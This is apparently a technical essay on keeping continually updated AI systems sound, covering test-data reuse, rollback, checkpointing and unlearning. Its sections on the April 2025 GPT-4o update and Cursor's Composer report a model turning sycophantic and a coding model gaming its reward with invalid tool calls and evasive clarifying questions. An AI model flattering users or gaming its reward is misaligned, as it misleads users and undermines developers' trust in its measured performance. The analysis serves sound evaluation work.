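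Small gains can also raise the reference once they add up. A gain of 1 point may be too small to confirm, but each test compares the candidate with the old reference, so five such gains appear as a difference of 5 points. Until the reference is raised, the system can lose those gains without failing a test.

The rule needs no extra trials, but the developer has to store the reference versions, and deleting one ends the protection for its task. Ma and Wu have not measured how much the rule helps in practice, because the robot in their simulation often almost fully mastered a task at the first accepted update, which left little to gain afterwards.

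### When a test set stops being independent

A test score is evidence of how a candidate will perform on new cases only if the candidate does not depend on the test data. The first candidate usually meets this condition. If the developer uses the score to change the system and then tests it again on the same examples, the next candidate depends slightly on those examples. After many rounds, the system may fit their peculiarities even if it never trained on them.

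*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. The training and holdout sets each contained 10,000 examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two options, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set.

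A short calculation explains the 63%. By chance, about 32% of the attributes pass the threshold in the training set, and 16% of those also pass it in the holdout set with the same sign, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. Their average holdout correlation is about 0.015 in the chosen direction. Adding up the 500 attributes gives a score with an average of 7.6 and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The average is therefore 0.34 standard deviations above zero, and a normally distributed score with that average is positive about 63% of the time. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, the analyst could no longer use it to detect that they were useless.

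Their remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst asks for a result, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus some random noise), the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the result holds up.
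3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If accuracy is 0.71 in training and 0.70 on the holdout set, the analyst sees 0.71. If it is 0.71 in training but 0.52 on the holdout set, the analyst sees roughly 0.52 and uses up one unit. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

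The main limit is that the guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose an analyst wants answers to 100 questions, each correct to within 5 points, with a 5% risk of any error and a budget of ten. This takes about 55 million holdout examples with the constants in the proof. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with much looser settings, but the proof does not cover them. The method also assumes that future cases resemble the holdout set, and the developer needs new data once the budget is used up.

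### Returning only the decision

Returning only whether the candidate passed gives away less information, but it still leaks some. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* by simulating a developer who tried to overfit on purpose. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change was for the worse. The developer altered the weights of irrelevant variables and kept going in any direction that passed, testing 50 changes on the same 100 examples, each at the 10% significance level.

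In 75% of the runs, the test approved at least one inferior model. By the end, the model's AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the test indicated a rise of at least 0.02. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) With stricter procedures, at most 10% of runs had a wrong approval, as intended.

These procedures work because pass-or-fail results can form only a limited number of sequences. After three tests there are eight possible sequences, each of which could lead the developer to a different next candidate. A test that accounts for all of these candidates remains valid for whichever one the developer produces.

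Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this count to agents that improve themselves. Their rule, REUSE, tests K candidates in each round on the same examples and tells the agent only which one it accepted, if any. If p of the first t − 1 rounds ended in an acceptance, the number of possible histories is

(number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1) · K^p

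With eight candidates per round, two acceptances in nine rounds give 36 × 8² = 2,304 possible histories. The tenth round also has eight candidates, so the rule has to cover 18,432 possible comparisons. The total risk is 5%, and some of it is reserved for other rounds and other numbers of acceptances, so each comparison in this round is allowed a risk of about two billionths. A candidate can still pass with about 30 wins over the incumbent and no losses.

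Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. An acceptance was false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 reused test examples:

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain (points) |
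|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The second rule, like the betting test by ZayxShawn, sets no limit for the whole run. REUSE gained far more than the equal division, probably because it allows much more risk in the early rounds, when large improvements are still possible.

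The false acceptances did little harm here. Accepting the highest score led to as large a final gain as REUSE did, although the reused examples overstated that gain by 0.43 points. A developer who only wants a good final system might therefore not need the stricter rule. The rule matters more when each change is costly or when users need to know that each change was a real improvement.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

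Researchers have used some public benchmarks for years, and most of the progress on them has carried over to fresh data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that this is because successful methods are usually simple to describe. A method with a short description cannot contain much detail about the test examples.

In an experiment on eight datasets, agents based on the language model Claude Opus searched for better models. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores. Such limited feedback also makes the guarantee practical. With 5,000 test examples and 50 attempts, the margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 points at the seventh.

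The agents did overfit when they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. The harm thus depends on how hard the search exploits the validation data, and a self-improving agent may exploit it harder than a human researcher would.

Tests with many separate scores are easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a single score, the developer learns something useful only from a new record. With ten scores, a candidate can be the best on some combination of them, so the developer learns from many more candidates. For a fixed number of scores, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of scores also grows with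 that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions that sent each question to one of two models. When the feedback gave a score for each task, the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on unseen ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it gave only the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary development. But a system that learns in sequence usually has a score for each protected task, so its developer has reason not to use those scores when searching for a better candidate, and to diagnose failed candidates with other data.

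If developers can generate test cases, a simple alternative is to draw new ones. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent that analyses whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Its developers tested updates on randomly drawn scenarios instead of a fixed grid. As a result, they rejected twelve updates with which the agent too often declared non-equivalent products equivalent at sample sizes missing from the grid.

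### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New test cases do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

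The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 90% and user approval has 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more common, even though neither reward has changed and both may be useful.

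Before the release, the company's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

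None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh favorable measurements against the vague doubts of a few testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

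The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just made part of the reward. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. A larger A/B test would not have fixed this, since it would have measured the same approval more precisely.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, since a company that stopped every update that felt slightly off would also stop many good ones. But the testers' doubts concerned something that no evaluation had measured, which under the three-way rule in the previous section is a reason to defer the decision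 and collect evidence.

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and by Sunday, 27 April, had concluded that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

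The company then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment checks, and it planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to run early trials with volunteers for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations.

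OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reports no training runs that each left out one change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed. If the changes caused the problem only in combination, testing each one separately could not have revealed it.

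### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor makes this kind of decision about its coding assistant several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the process in March 2026. Cursor first collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of Composer, its coding model. A program turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Staff then run the new version on a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours.

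The cycle is short so that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. Learning from older data would be harder, and training could more easily push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. But a five-hour update cycle allows almost five updates a day, so an undetected loss of 0.1 points per update could add up to 14 points in a month. Jackson and colleagues describe a check for significant regressions but do not mention a fixed reference version.

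The model also found two ways to score well without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions Composer issues to read files or run commands. At first, the training program discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the lower reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

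The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while asking a question could not. Composer therefore began to put off risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so no single one looked wrong, but the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

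Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because users who want to get work done will not put up with them. Each trick then alerts developers to a fault. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which users notice at once. It is less convincing for faults that users like, as the GPT-4o update showed, or for slow changes like the goblin habit, which grew over several releases.

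### Rules for systems that keep changing

Regulators face the same question when they approve a product that will keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" medical algorithms and required a separate review of later updates. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance their planned changes and how they would check them, then release those changes without further review. Feng and colleagues pointed out in their study of bio-creep that the proposal did not specify how the checks should work.

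Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA will not review each later update, so the reference version, the permitted loss and the reuse of test data need attention when it reviews the plan.

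The European Union's AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems plan changes in advance, and a change covered by the original assessment does not need a new one. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

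## Going back to an earlier version and redoing later updates

When a harmful update has passed every test and been released, the quickest repair is a rollback. The developer restores a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) from before the update and gives up everything the system has learned since. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days of the April 2025 update, so little later learning was lost.

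### When rollback is worth its price

Rollback needs no new training, but it discards every good update made since the checkpoint along with the bad one. In an invented example, a developer saves a checkpoint every ten updates, each sound update raises the system's score by 0.5 points, and update 14 permanently lowers it by 6. If the developer notices the fault after update 16, restoring checkpoint 10 recovers 6 points and loses five sound updates, worth 2.5. After update 22, the gain and the loss are almost equal. After update 50, a rollback would lose 39 sound updates, worth 19.5 points, so the system would score higher with the fault left in.

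Rollback also requires a checkpoint from before the fault. If update 14 caused the fault and the developer has kept only checkpoints 30, 40 and 50, all of them are too late. A developer who has kept every checkpoint can find the newest sound one by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeating. Searching a thousand checkpoints this way takes about ten tests. The method relies on the fault having appeared at one point and stayed detectable since. The goblin habit grew over several releases, so it had no single starting point, and an accuracy test would have missed the colour bias that Lee and colleagues studied.

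Training logs can narrow the search for a bad update. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) studied how a client can check a company that fine-tunes a model on its behalf. They ranked training steps by unusual changes in the loss and unusually large or small changes in the weights. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the company had skipped the update. They also point out that after a bad step, the company may compute every later step correctly from the corrupted state, so checking one of those later steps alone would find nothing wrong.

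### Redoing the later updates

A developer who wants to keep the later learning can rerun the sequence from the checkpoint without the bad update, as in the test for inherited error. If there is a checkpoint every ten updates and update 14 of 50 is found to be bad, the developer restarts from the checkpoint saved after update 10 and redoes updates 11 to 13 and 15 to 50, 39 updates in all. A checkpoint saved right after update 13 would reduce this to 36, while starting from scratch would take 49.

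More frequent checkpoints save some work but use more storage. The table covers the case where the developer finds the fault after update 50 and each of the 50 updates is equally likely to be the bad one. The saved states include the starting point.

| Updates between checkpoints | Saved states | Average number of updates to redo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 29 |
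| 25 | 2 | 36.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 49 |

Saving every state instead of every tenth one takes ten times the storage and avoids redoing only 4.5 updates on average. The other 24.5 come after the bad update and have to be redone however many checkpoints were saved. A developer who expects to catch most faults quickly could keep many recent checkpoints and only a few old ones.

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. Xia and colleagues list the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Without these, training can take a different course even though the restored weights look right. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two averages per weight, so a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

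That much storage is still cheap compared with computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) quotes Google Cloud prices of $0.026 per gigabyte per month for storage and at least $0.25 per hour for a graphics processor. At those prices, storing 84 gigabytes for a month cost about as much as nine hours on the cheapest processor, which could not have trained such a model. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that keeping many snapshots of an agent that learns continually might become prohibitively expensive, especially if the agent has a large memory.

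To repeat training exactly, a developer also needs a log of how it ran. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the boundaries between steps. Each small batch needed a 32-byte log entry, plus a list of example identifiers. The replay began from a checkpoint saved before the first unwanted example, kept every batch in its original place and gave the unwanted examples a weight of zero. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the resulting weights and optimiser state matched those of a separately run reference bit for bit. The test ran on a single processor with a fixed software setup. Without such a log, a developer generally can't get the same guarantee afterwards.

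The amount of retraining depends on where the unwanted examples lie. If m examples are scattered at random through training, the first one comes, on average, 1/(m + 1) of the way through. With one example, the developer has to redo half the run on average, and with 400 examples, 99.75% of it. A corrupted episode is easier to undo because its examples arrive together. But if the system uses replay, the buffer spreads them over later updates, so the developer has to restore the buffer along with the weights.

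### Limiting the work with separate shards

A developer can reduce the work much further by arranging the training in advance so that each example affects only part of the system. Bourtoule and colleagues designed such a method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), for people who ask a company to delete their data:

1. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models exchange nothing during training.
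2. Within a shard, the developer divides the data into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The program saves the model's state before adding each slice.
3. In use, every model makes a prediction, and the system takes a majority vote or averages the predictions.
4. To remove an example, the developer restores the state saved before its slice and redoes the training of that one model from there.

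With 20 shards, removing one example means retraining on about a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less. With four slices, the training stages cover one, two, three and four slices, or ten units of work in total. Removing an example from the last slice takes four units, removing one from the first takes all ten, and the average is 7.5. With any number of slices, the average stays above two thirds of the total, so slicing alone makes removal at most 1.5 times faster on average.

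Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. By their formulas, a single removal should be about 30 times faster than full retraining. But multiple removals usually fall in different shards, and eight removals affect about seven of the 20 on average. Eight removals from a set of shopping records were 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 removals from photographs of house numbers were 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on both datasets.

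Accuracy fell much more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, and 39 removals were only 1.36 times faster. Each of the 20 models learned from only about 64 images per class, compared with about 1,280 for a single model. Pretraining avoids much of this loss. When the models started from a network already trained on ImageNet and learned CIFAR-100 in ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than a point and ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

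The same idea can shorten the repair of a system that learns in sequence. Suppose five separate models are updated in rotation, so that one of them learns from episodes 4, 9, 14 and so on up to 49. If a checkpoint precedes update 14, the developer has to redo seven later updates instead of 36. As with separate adapters, the drawback is that the models cannot build on what the others have learned.

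Developers can also group data by risk. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated users in three countries who asked for deletion at different rates, and put the data most likely to need removal into fewer, smaller shards. This reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A developer worried about corrupted episodes could likewise put data from the least trusted sources in a separate shard.

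### How saved data can bring the error back

Redoing the later updates removes a fault only if the later data are free of it. In the one-number model, suppose that w is 1 after the first update and a faulty second update moves it to 5.5. The third target is the model's own output, so the saved target is 5.5. The developer finds the fault, goes back to w = 1, leaves out the second update and redoes the third with a = 0.5:

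with the saved target: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.25

with a new target from the restored model: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

Using the saved target brings back half of the error, even though the developer has removed the faulty update and repeated the later one correctly. If the four updates after it also used saved outputs of 5.5, w would rise to 5.36, almost its faulty value. The developer must therefore regenerate these targets with the restored model.

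Later updates can't always be redone. A developer can have the restored model write new examples, but can't collect last month's users' reactions to them. If Cursor's coding model received a bad update, for instance, many of the later rewards would be for edits that a sound model might never have made. The developer would have to discard those data or accept that some of the fault may return. The fault may also have influenced which updates the developer accepted. A candidate that failed when compared with the faulty model might pass when compared with the restored one, so the developer needs to repeat the acceptance tests too.

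### What the records have to contain

A developer can separate sound data from suspect data only by knowing which version of which model produced them. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Google engineers, recommend that every prediction carry information about the model that made it. For recovery, each update needs a record of at least these items:

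| Item | Use in recovery |
|---|---|
| The episode's data, with an identifier for each example | Repeating the update or leaving out particular examples |
| The parent checkpoint | Finding every later version that descends from a bad update |
| The model version behind each generated example, label or rated answer | Finding data to discard or generate again |
| Seeds, order of examples, training settings and software versions | Repeating the update exactly |
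| Test results and the decision to accept or reject | Finding the last version known to be sound |

Recording only each model's parent checkpoint would miss some of the damage. If update 14 is bad and version 30 generated training examples for a different product's model, that model shares no checkpoint with the faulty one, and only a record of which model generated the examples links the two.

### What databases can do that shared weights cannot

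Database engineers have a more precise remedy than rollback for a similar problem. If a transaction in a bank's database credits the wrong amount, later transactions may use the wrong balance. The usual repair, point-in-time recovery, works like a rollback. It restores the database to its state just before the mistake and cancels every later transaction, possibly thousands. Staff then have to resubmit these, often by hand, and some may give different results the second time.

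Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006), in *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions*, avoid most of this by logging what each transaction reads as well as what it writes. Starting from the bad transaction, the program marks the values it wrote, then every transaction that read one of them, then the values those transactions wrote, and so on. Their example has six transactions on four values, W, X, Y and Z:

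| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | X | X | Removed |
| 2 | W, Y | W | Kept |
| 3 | X, Y | X | Removed |
| 4 | Y, Z | Y | Kept |
| 5 | X, Z | Z | Removed |
| 6 | W, Z | W | Removed |

Transaction 5 used the X that transaction 3 had written, and transaction 6 used the Z that transaction 5 had written, so both depend on the mistake. Transaction 4 read Z before transaction 5 changed it, so the database keeps transaction 4. The database stores all earlier versions of each value, so it can hide the bad versions and show the last good ones. W, for instance, returns to the value that transaction 2 gave it. Point-in-time recovery would have cancelled transactions 2 and 4 as well.

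This method doesn't help when all updates train the same weights. Each training step reads and changes nearly all the weights, so the program would mark every update after the bad one. Bourtoule and colleagues give this as one reason removing data from a model is hard. Marking also treats dependence as all or nothing, even though an early error may have shrunk to a thousandth of its size by the time it reaches a later update. The method does help when updates change separate parts of the system, as with SISA's shards or adapters trained on separate tasks.

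The comparison also fails for transactions that only read. Lomet and colleagues ignore these because they cannot corrupt the database. Answering a user's question also changes nothing at the time, but the answer may later become training data for the same model or another one. A log for a learning system therefore has to include the system's outputs.

### Systems that have adapted to the fault

Even a successful repair can make a larger system worse if other parts of it have adapted to the fault. Sculley and colleagues describe "correction cascades", in which a team that has a model for one problem trains a second model to correct the first one's output for a slightly different problem. Other teams may then add corrections on top of that.

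Suppose a model predicts delivery times that are 10 minutes too short, and a second model has learned to add 10 minutes. If a developer fixes the first model but not the second, customers see times that are 10 minutes too long. Rolling back the first model can cause the same error if the second model learned its correction after the faulty update. Sculley and colleagues call the extreme case of this problem an improvement deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

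The developer may not know that the second model exists, because other teams can read predictions from a shared file or log without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to the predictions so that every user is known. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old output in service until the team has checked the new one, which gives the owners of dependent models time to retrain them. A longer-term remedy is to train the first model to handle both problems, with an added input that indicates which problem applies.

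### Restoring written memory

Agent memory is easier to roll back than model weights because it is a set of text files. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that developers can read written memories and remove them if an agent drifts too far, which they usually can't do with changes to weights.

Miao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *KARMA*, built snapshots into an agent that recommends changes to merchants' advertising budgets, bids and product choices. The agent's knowledge is a directory of six files covering topics such as its role, rules of thumb and constraints. In each cycle, the program copies the directory, and a language model analyzes the agent's successes and failures and makes at most three edits to the files. The agent then attempts 160 validation cases. The program restores the copy unless the agent's score rises by at least 1 point out of 100.

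In one cycle, most of the failures involved the wrong type of action, and the language model deleted two rules and rewrote a third in response. The validation score fell from 41.25 to 34.38, and the program restored the old rules. The restoration did not erase the evidence, because a journal outside the directory held the text before and after each edit. The records for each cycle link the failures that prompted the edits, the edits, fingerprints of the knowledge (short codes that change whenever the text does) and the validation result. This covers most of the items in the table above. Each rule also has a permanent identifier and a note of its source. In one case, the agent cited two new rules by number when it explained a corrected decision.

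Like other acceptance tests, this one let some harmful edits through. One of them raised the validation score for automotive products by 5 points but lowered the score on unseen cases by 3.13. The experiments restored a snapshot only right after a failed edit. Repairing a fault several cycles later would be harder, because the language model chose each later edit by studying decisions that the agent had made under the faulty rule. Restoring the files would take moments, but a cycle took about four and a half hours and 41 million tokens with the model Qwen3.8-Max. If the second of six cycles proved faulty, redoing the last four would take about 18 hours.

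A log of reads would not shorten this repair by much, because the agent has all six files in view for every decision, so any later edit could depend on any earlier rule. The database method suits agents that retrieve a few records per task, like those Xiong and colleagues studied. If such an agent logs which records it retrieved before writing a new one, a developer can trace a bad record to the ones it influenced and leave the rest of the memory in place.

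## Removing one past update from the current model

Redoing every update after a bad one can take more computation than a developer has, and the data for those updates may be gone. An alternative is to edit the current model. If the developer saved the weights before and after the bad update, the difference between them is the change that the update made, and subtracting it from the current weights would take a single step.

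### Why subtraction removes the wrong amount

In the one-number model with targets 2, 10 and 4 and a = 0.5, the corrupted second update raised w from 1 to 5.5, a change of 4.5. After the third update, w is 4.75. Subtracting 4.5 gives 0.25, but without the second update, the third would have moved w from 1 to 2.5.

Subtracting the full 4.5 removes too much because the third update had already halved the effect of the second, leaving only 2.25. The problem gets worse with more updates. Ten updates after the bad one, only about a thousandth of its effect remains, so subtracting 4.5 would cause an error about a thousand times larger than the one the developer wanted to remove.

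The right fraction is easy to calculate here because every later update multiplies the change by 1 − a. With many weights, and a penalty λ on weight changes, each later update i multiplies it by a matrix:

(H_i + λI)⁻¹ λ

H_i is the curvature of that update's loss, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the bad update raised two weights by 4.5 each, and the loss of one later update with λ = 1 depended only on the first weight, with a curvature of 1. The later update halved the change to the first weight and didn't affect the change to the second, so the developer should subtract 2.25 from the first weight and 4.5 from the second.

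In a deep network, the curvature also depends on the current weights. The bad update changed the weights from which the later updates started, so without it they would have followed a different path with different curvature. A developer can't recover the product of these matrices from the final weights. Even a developer who recorded the curvature has it only for the path that training took.

### A case where subtraction is exact

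Subtraction does work if the developer applies it to sums over the data instead of to the weights. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) proves this for a frozen pretrained network with a trainable last layer. The layer uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Its best weights depend on the data only through two sums:

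W = (S + γI)⁻¹ G

S is the sum of the products of the features with one another, G is the sum of the products of features and targets, and γ is the strength of the penalty. To remove an episode, the developer subtracts its contribution from both sums and solves again.

Suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, the targets are 2, 10 and 4, and γ = 1. Then S = 3, G = 16 and the weight is 16/(3 + 1) = 4. Without the target of 10, S = 2, G = 6 and the weight is 6/(2 + 1) = 2, exactly what training on the other two targets would give. The order of the episodes makes no difference because S and G are sums. The guarantee covers only the last layer, so if the corrupted episode also helped train the frozen network, its influence there remains.

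### Never learned, or learned correctly

A developer may want the system to behave as if it had never learned from an episode, or as if it had learned from a correct version. Research on unlearning mostly pursues the first goal. Its usual standard is retrain equivalence, which means that the model behaves the same as one retrained without the removed data. This is the right goal when someone asks a company to delete their data. When an episode had wrong labels and the right ones are available, the developer usually wants the system to behave as if it had learned from the right ones.

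The two goals lead to different models. In the example, never learning the second episode gives w = 2.5, and learning it with the correct target of 2 gives 2.75. Training the current model on the corrected episode reaches neither value, since it only moves w from 4.75 to 3.375. Even perfect unlearning followed by training on the corrected episode gives 2.25 instead of 2.75, because the episode now comes last and counts for more than it would have in its original place. This still reduces the error from 2, if nothing is done, to 0.5.

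### The same unlearning rule applied to two histories

Most practical unlearning methods for language models are local, meaning they use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on those data. Local methods are attractive because the computation they need doesn't grow with the amount of data the model should keep. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a local method cannot achieve retrain equivalence for every model trained in stages.

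The one-number model shows why. Suppose two systems learn the targets 2 and 10 in opposite orders. The one that learns 10 last ends at 5.5, and the one that learns it first ends at 3.5. The developer now wants both to forget the 10. Their retrained counterpart is the same, a system that learned only the 2 and has w = 1. Gradient ascent on the loss (w − 10)² with a step size of 0.05 multiplies the distance from 10 by 1.1 at each step:

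| Steps of gradient ascent | w if 10 came last | w if 10 came first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.01 | 1.35 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 1.23 | −2.67 | 3.90 |
| 20 | −20.27 | −33.73 | 13.46 |

One system gets close to 1 after three steps and the other after seven, so no single number of steps suits both. With more steps, both systems move past the target and keep going.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. Two models learn datasets A and B in opposite orders, and each stage has a penalty on moving away from the previous weights. Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent. They measure the distance between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions on test inputs, and retrain equivalence holds if the distance to the retrained model is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The proof has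 three steps:

1. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is a linear function of the weights. When one model's step is subtracted from the other's, the targets cancel, so each step turns the difference Δ between the models into (I + M)Δ. Here M = (2η/k)XᵀX, where η is the step size and X holds the k inputs to forget.
2. Along the directions that those inputs use, M is positive, so the difference grows at every step. Along all other directions it stays the same.
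3. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two training orders almost certainly leave some difference along the growing directions, and a large enough test set detects it.

The distance between the models therefore grows exponentially after enough steps. Once it exceeds 4ε, the two models can't both be within ε of the same retrained model.

At least one of the two unlearned models must end up far from the retrained model it should match, even if the two have different retrained counterparts, as they might if the order of the remaining stages matters. This is because the distance between the two retrained models is fixed, while the gap between the unlearned ones keeps growing. A more serious limit is that the proof concerns long runs of gradient ascent, which developers avoid because they ruin the model.

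### Four training orders in language models

Yu and colleagues tested short training runs on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. All four versions of a model therefore had the same retrained counterpart, a model trained only on the other three stages. The researchers then made each version unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

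The results depended on the order for every model and method. After gradient ascent on the largest Qwen model, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by 28 percentage points between the most and least favourable orders. The differences appeared within a few steps. Yu and colleagues did not produce the retrained counterpart for comparison, so the experiments don't show which order came closest to it, only that at most one of several widely different versions could match it.

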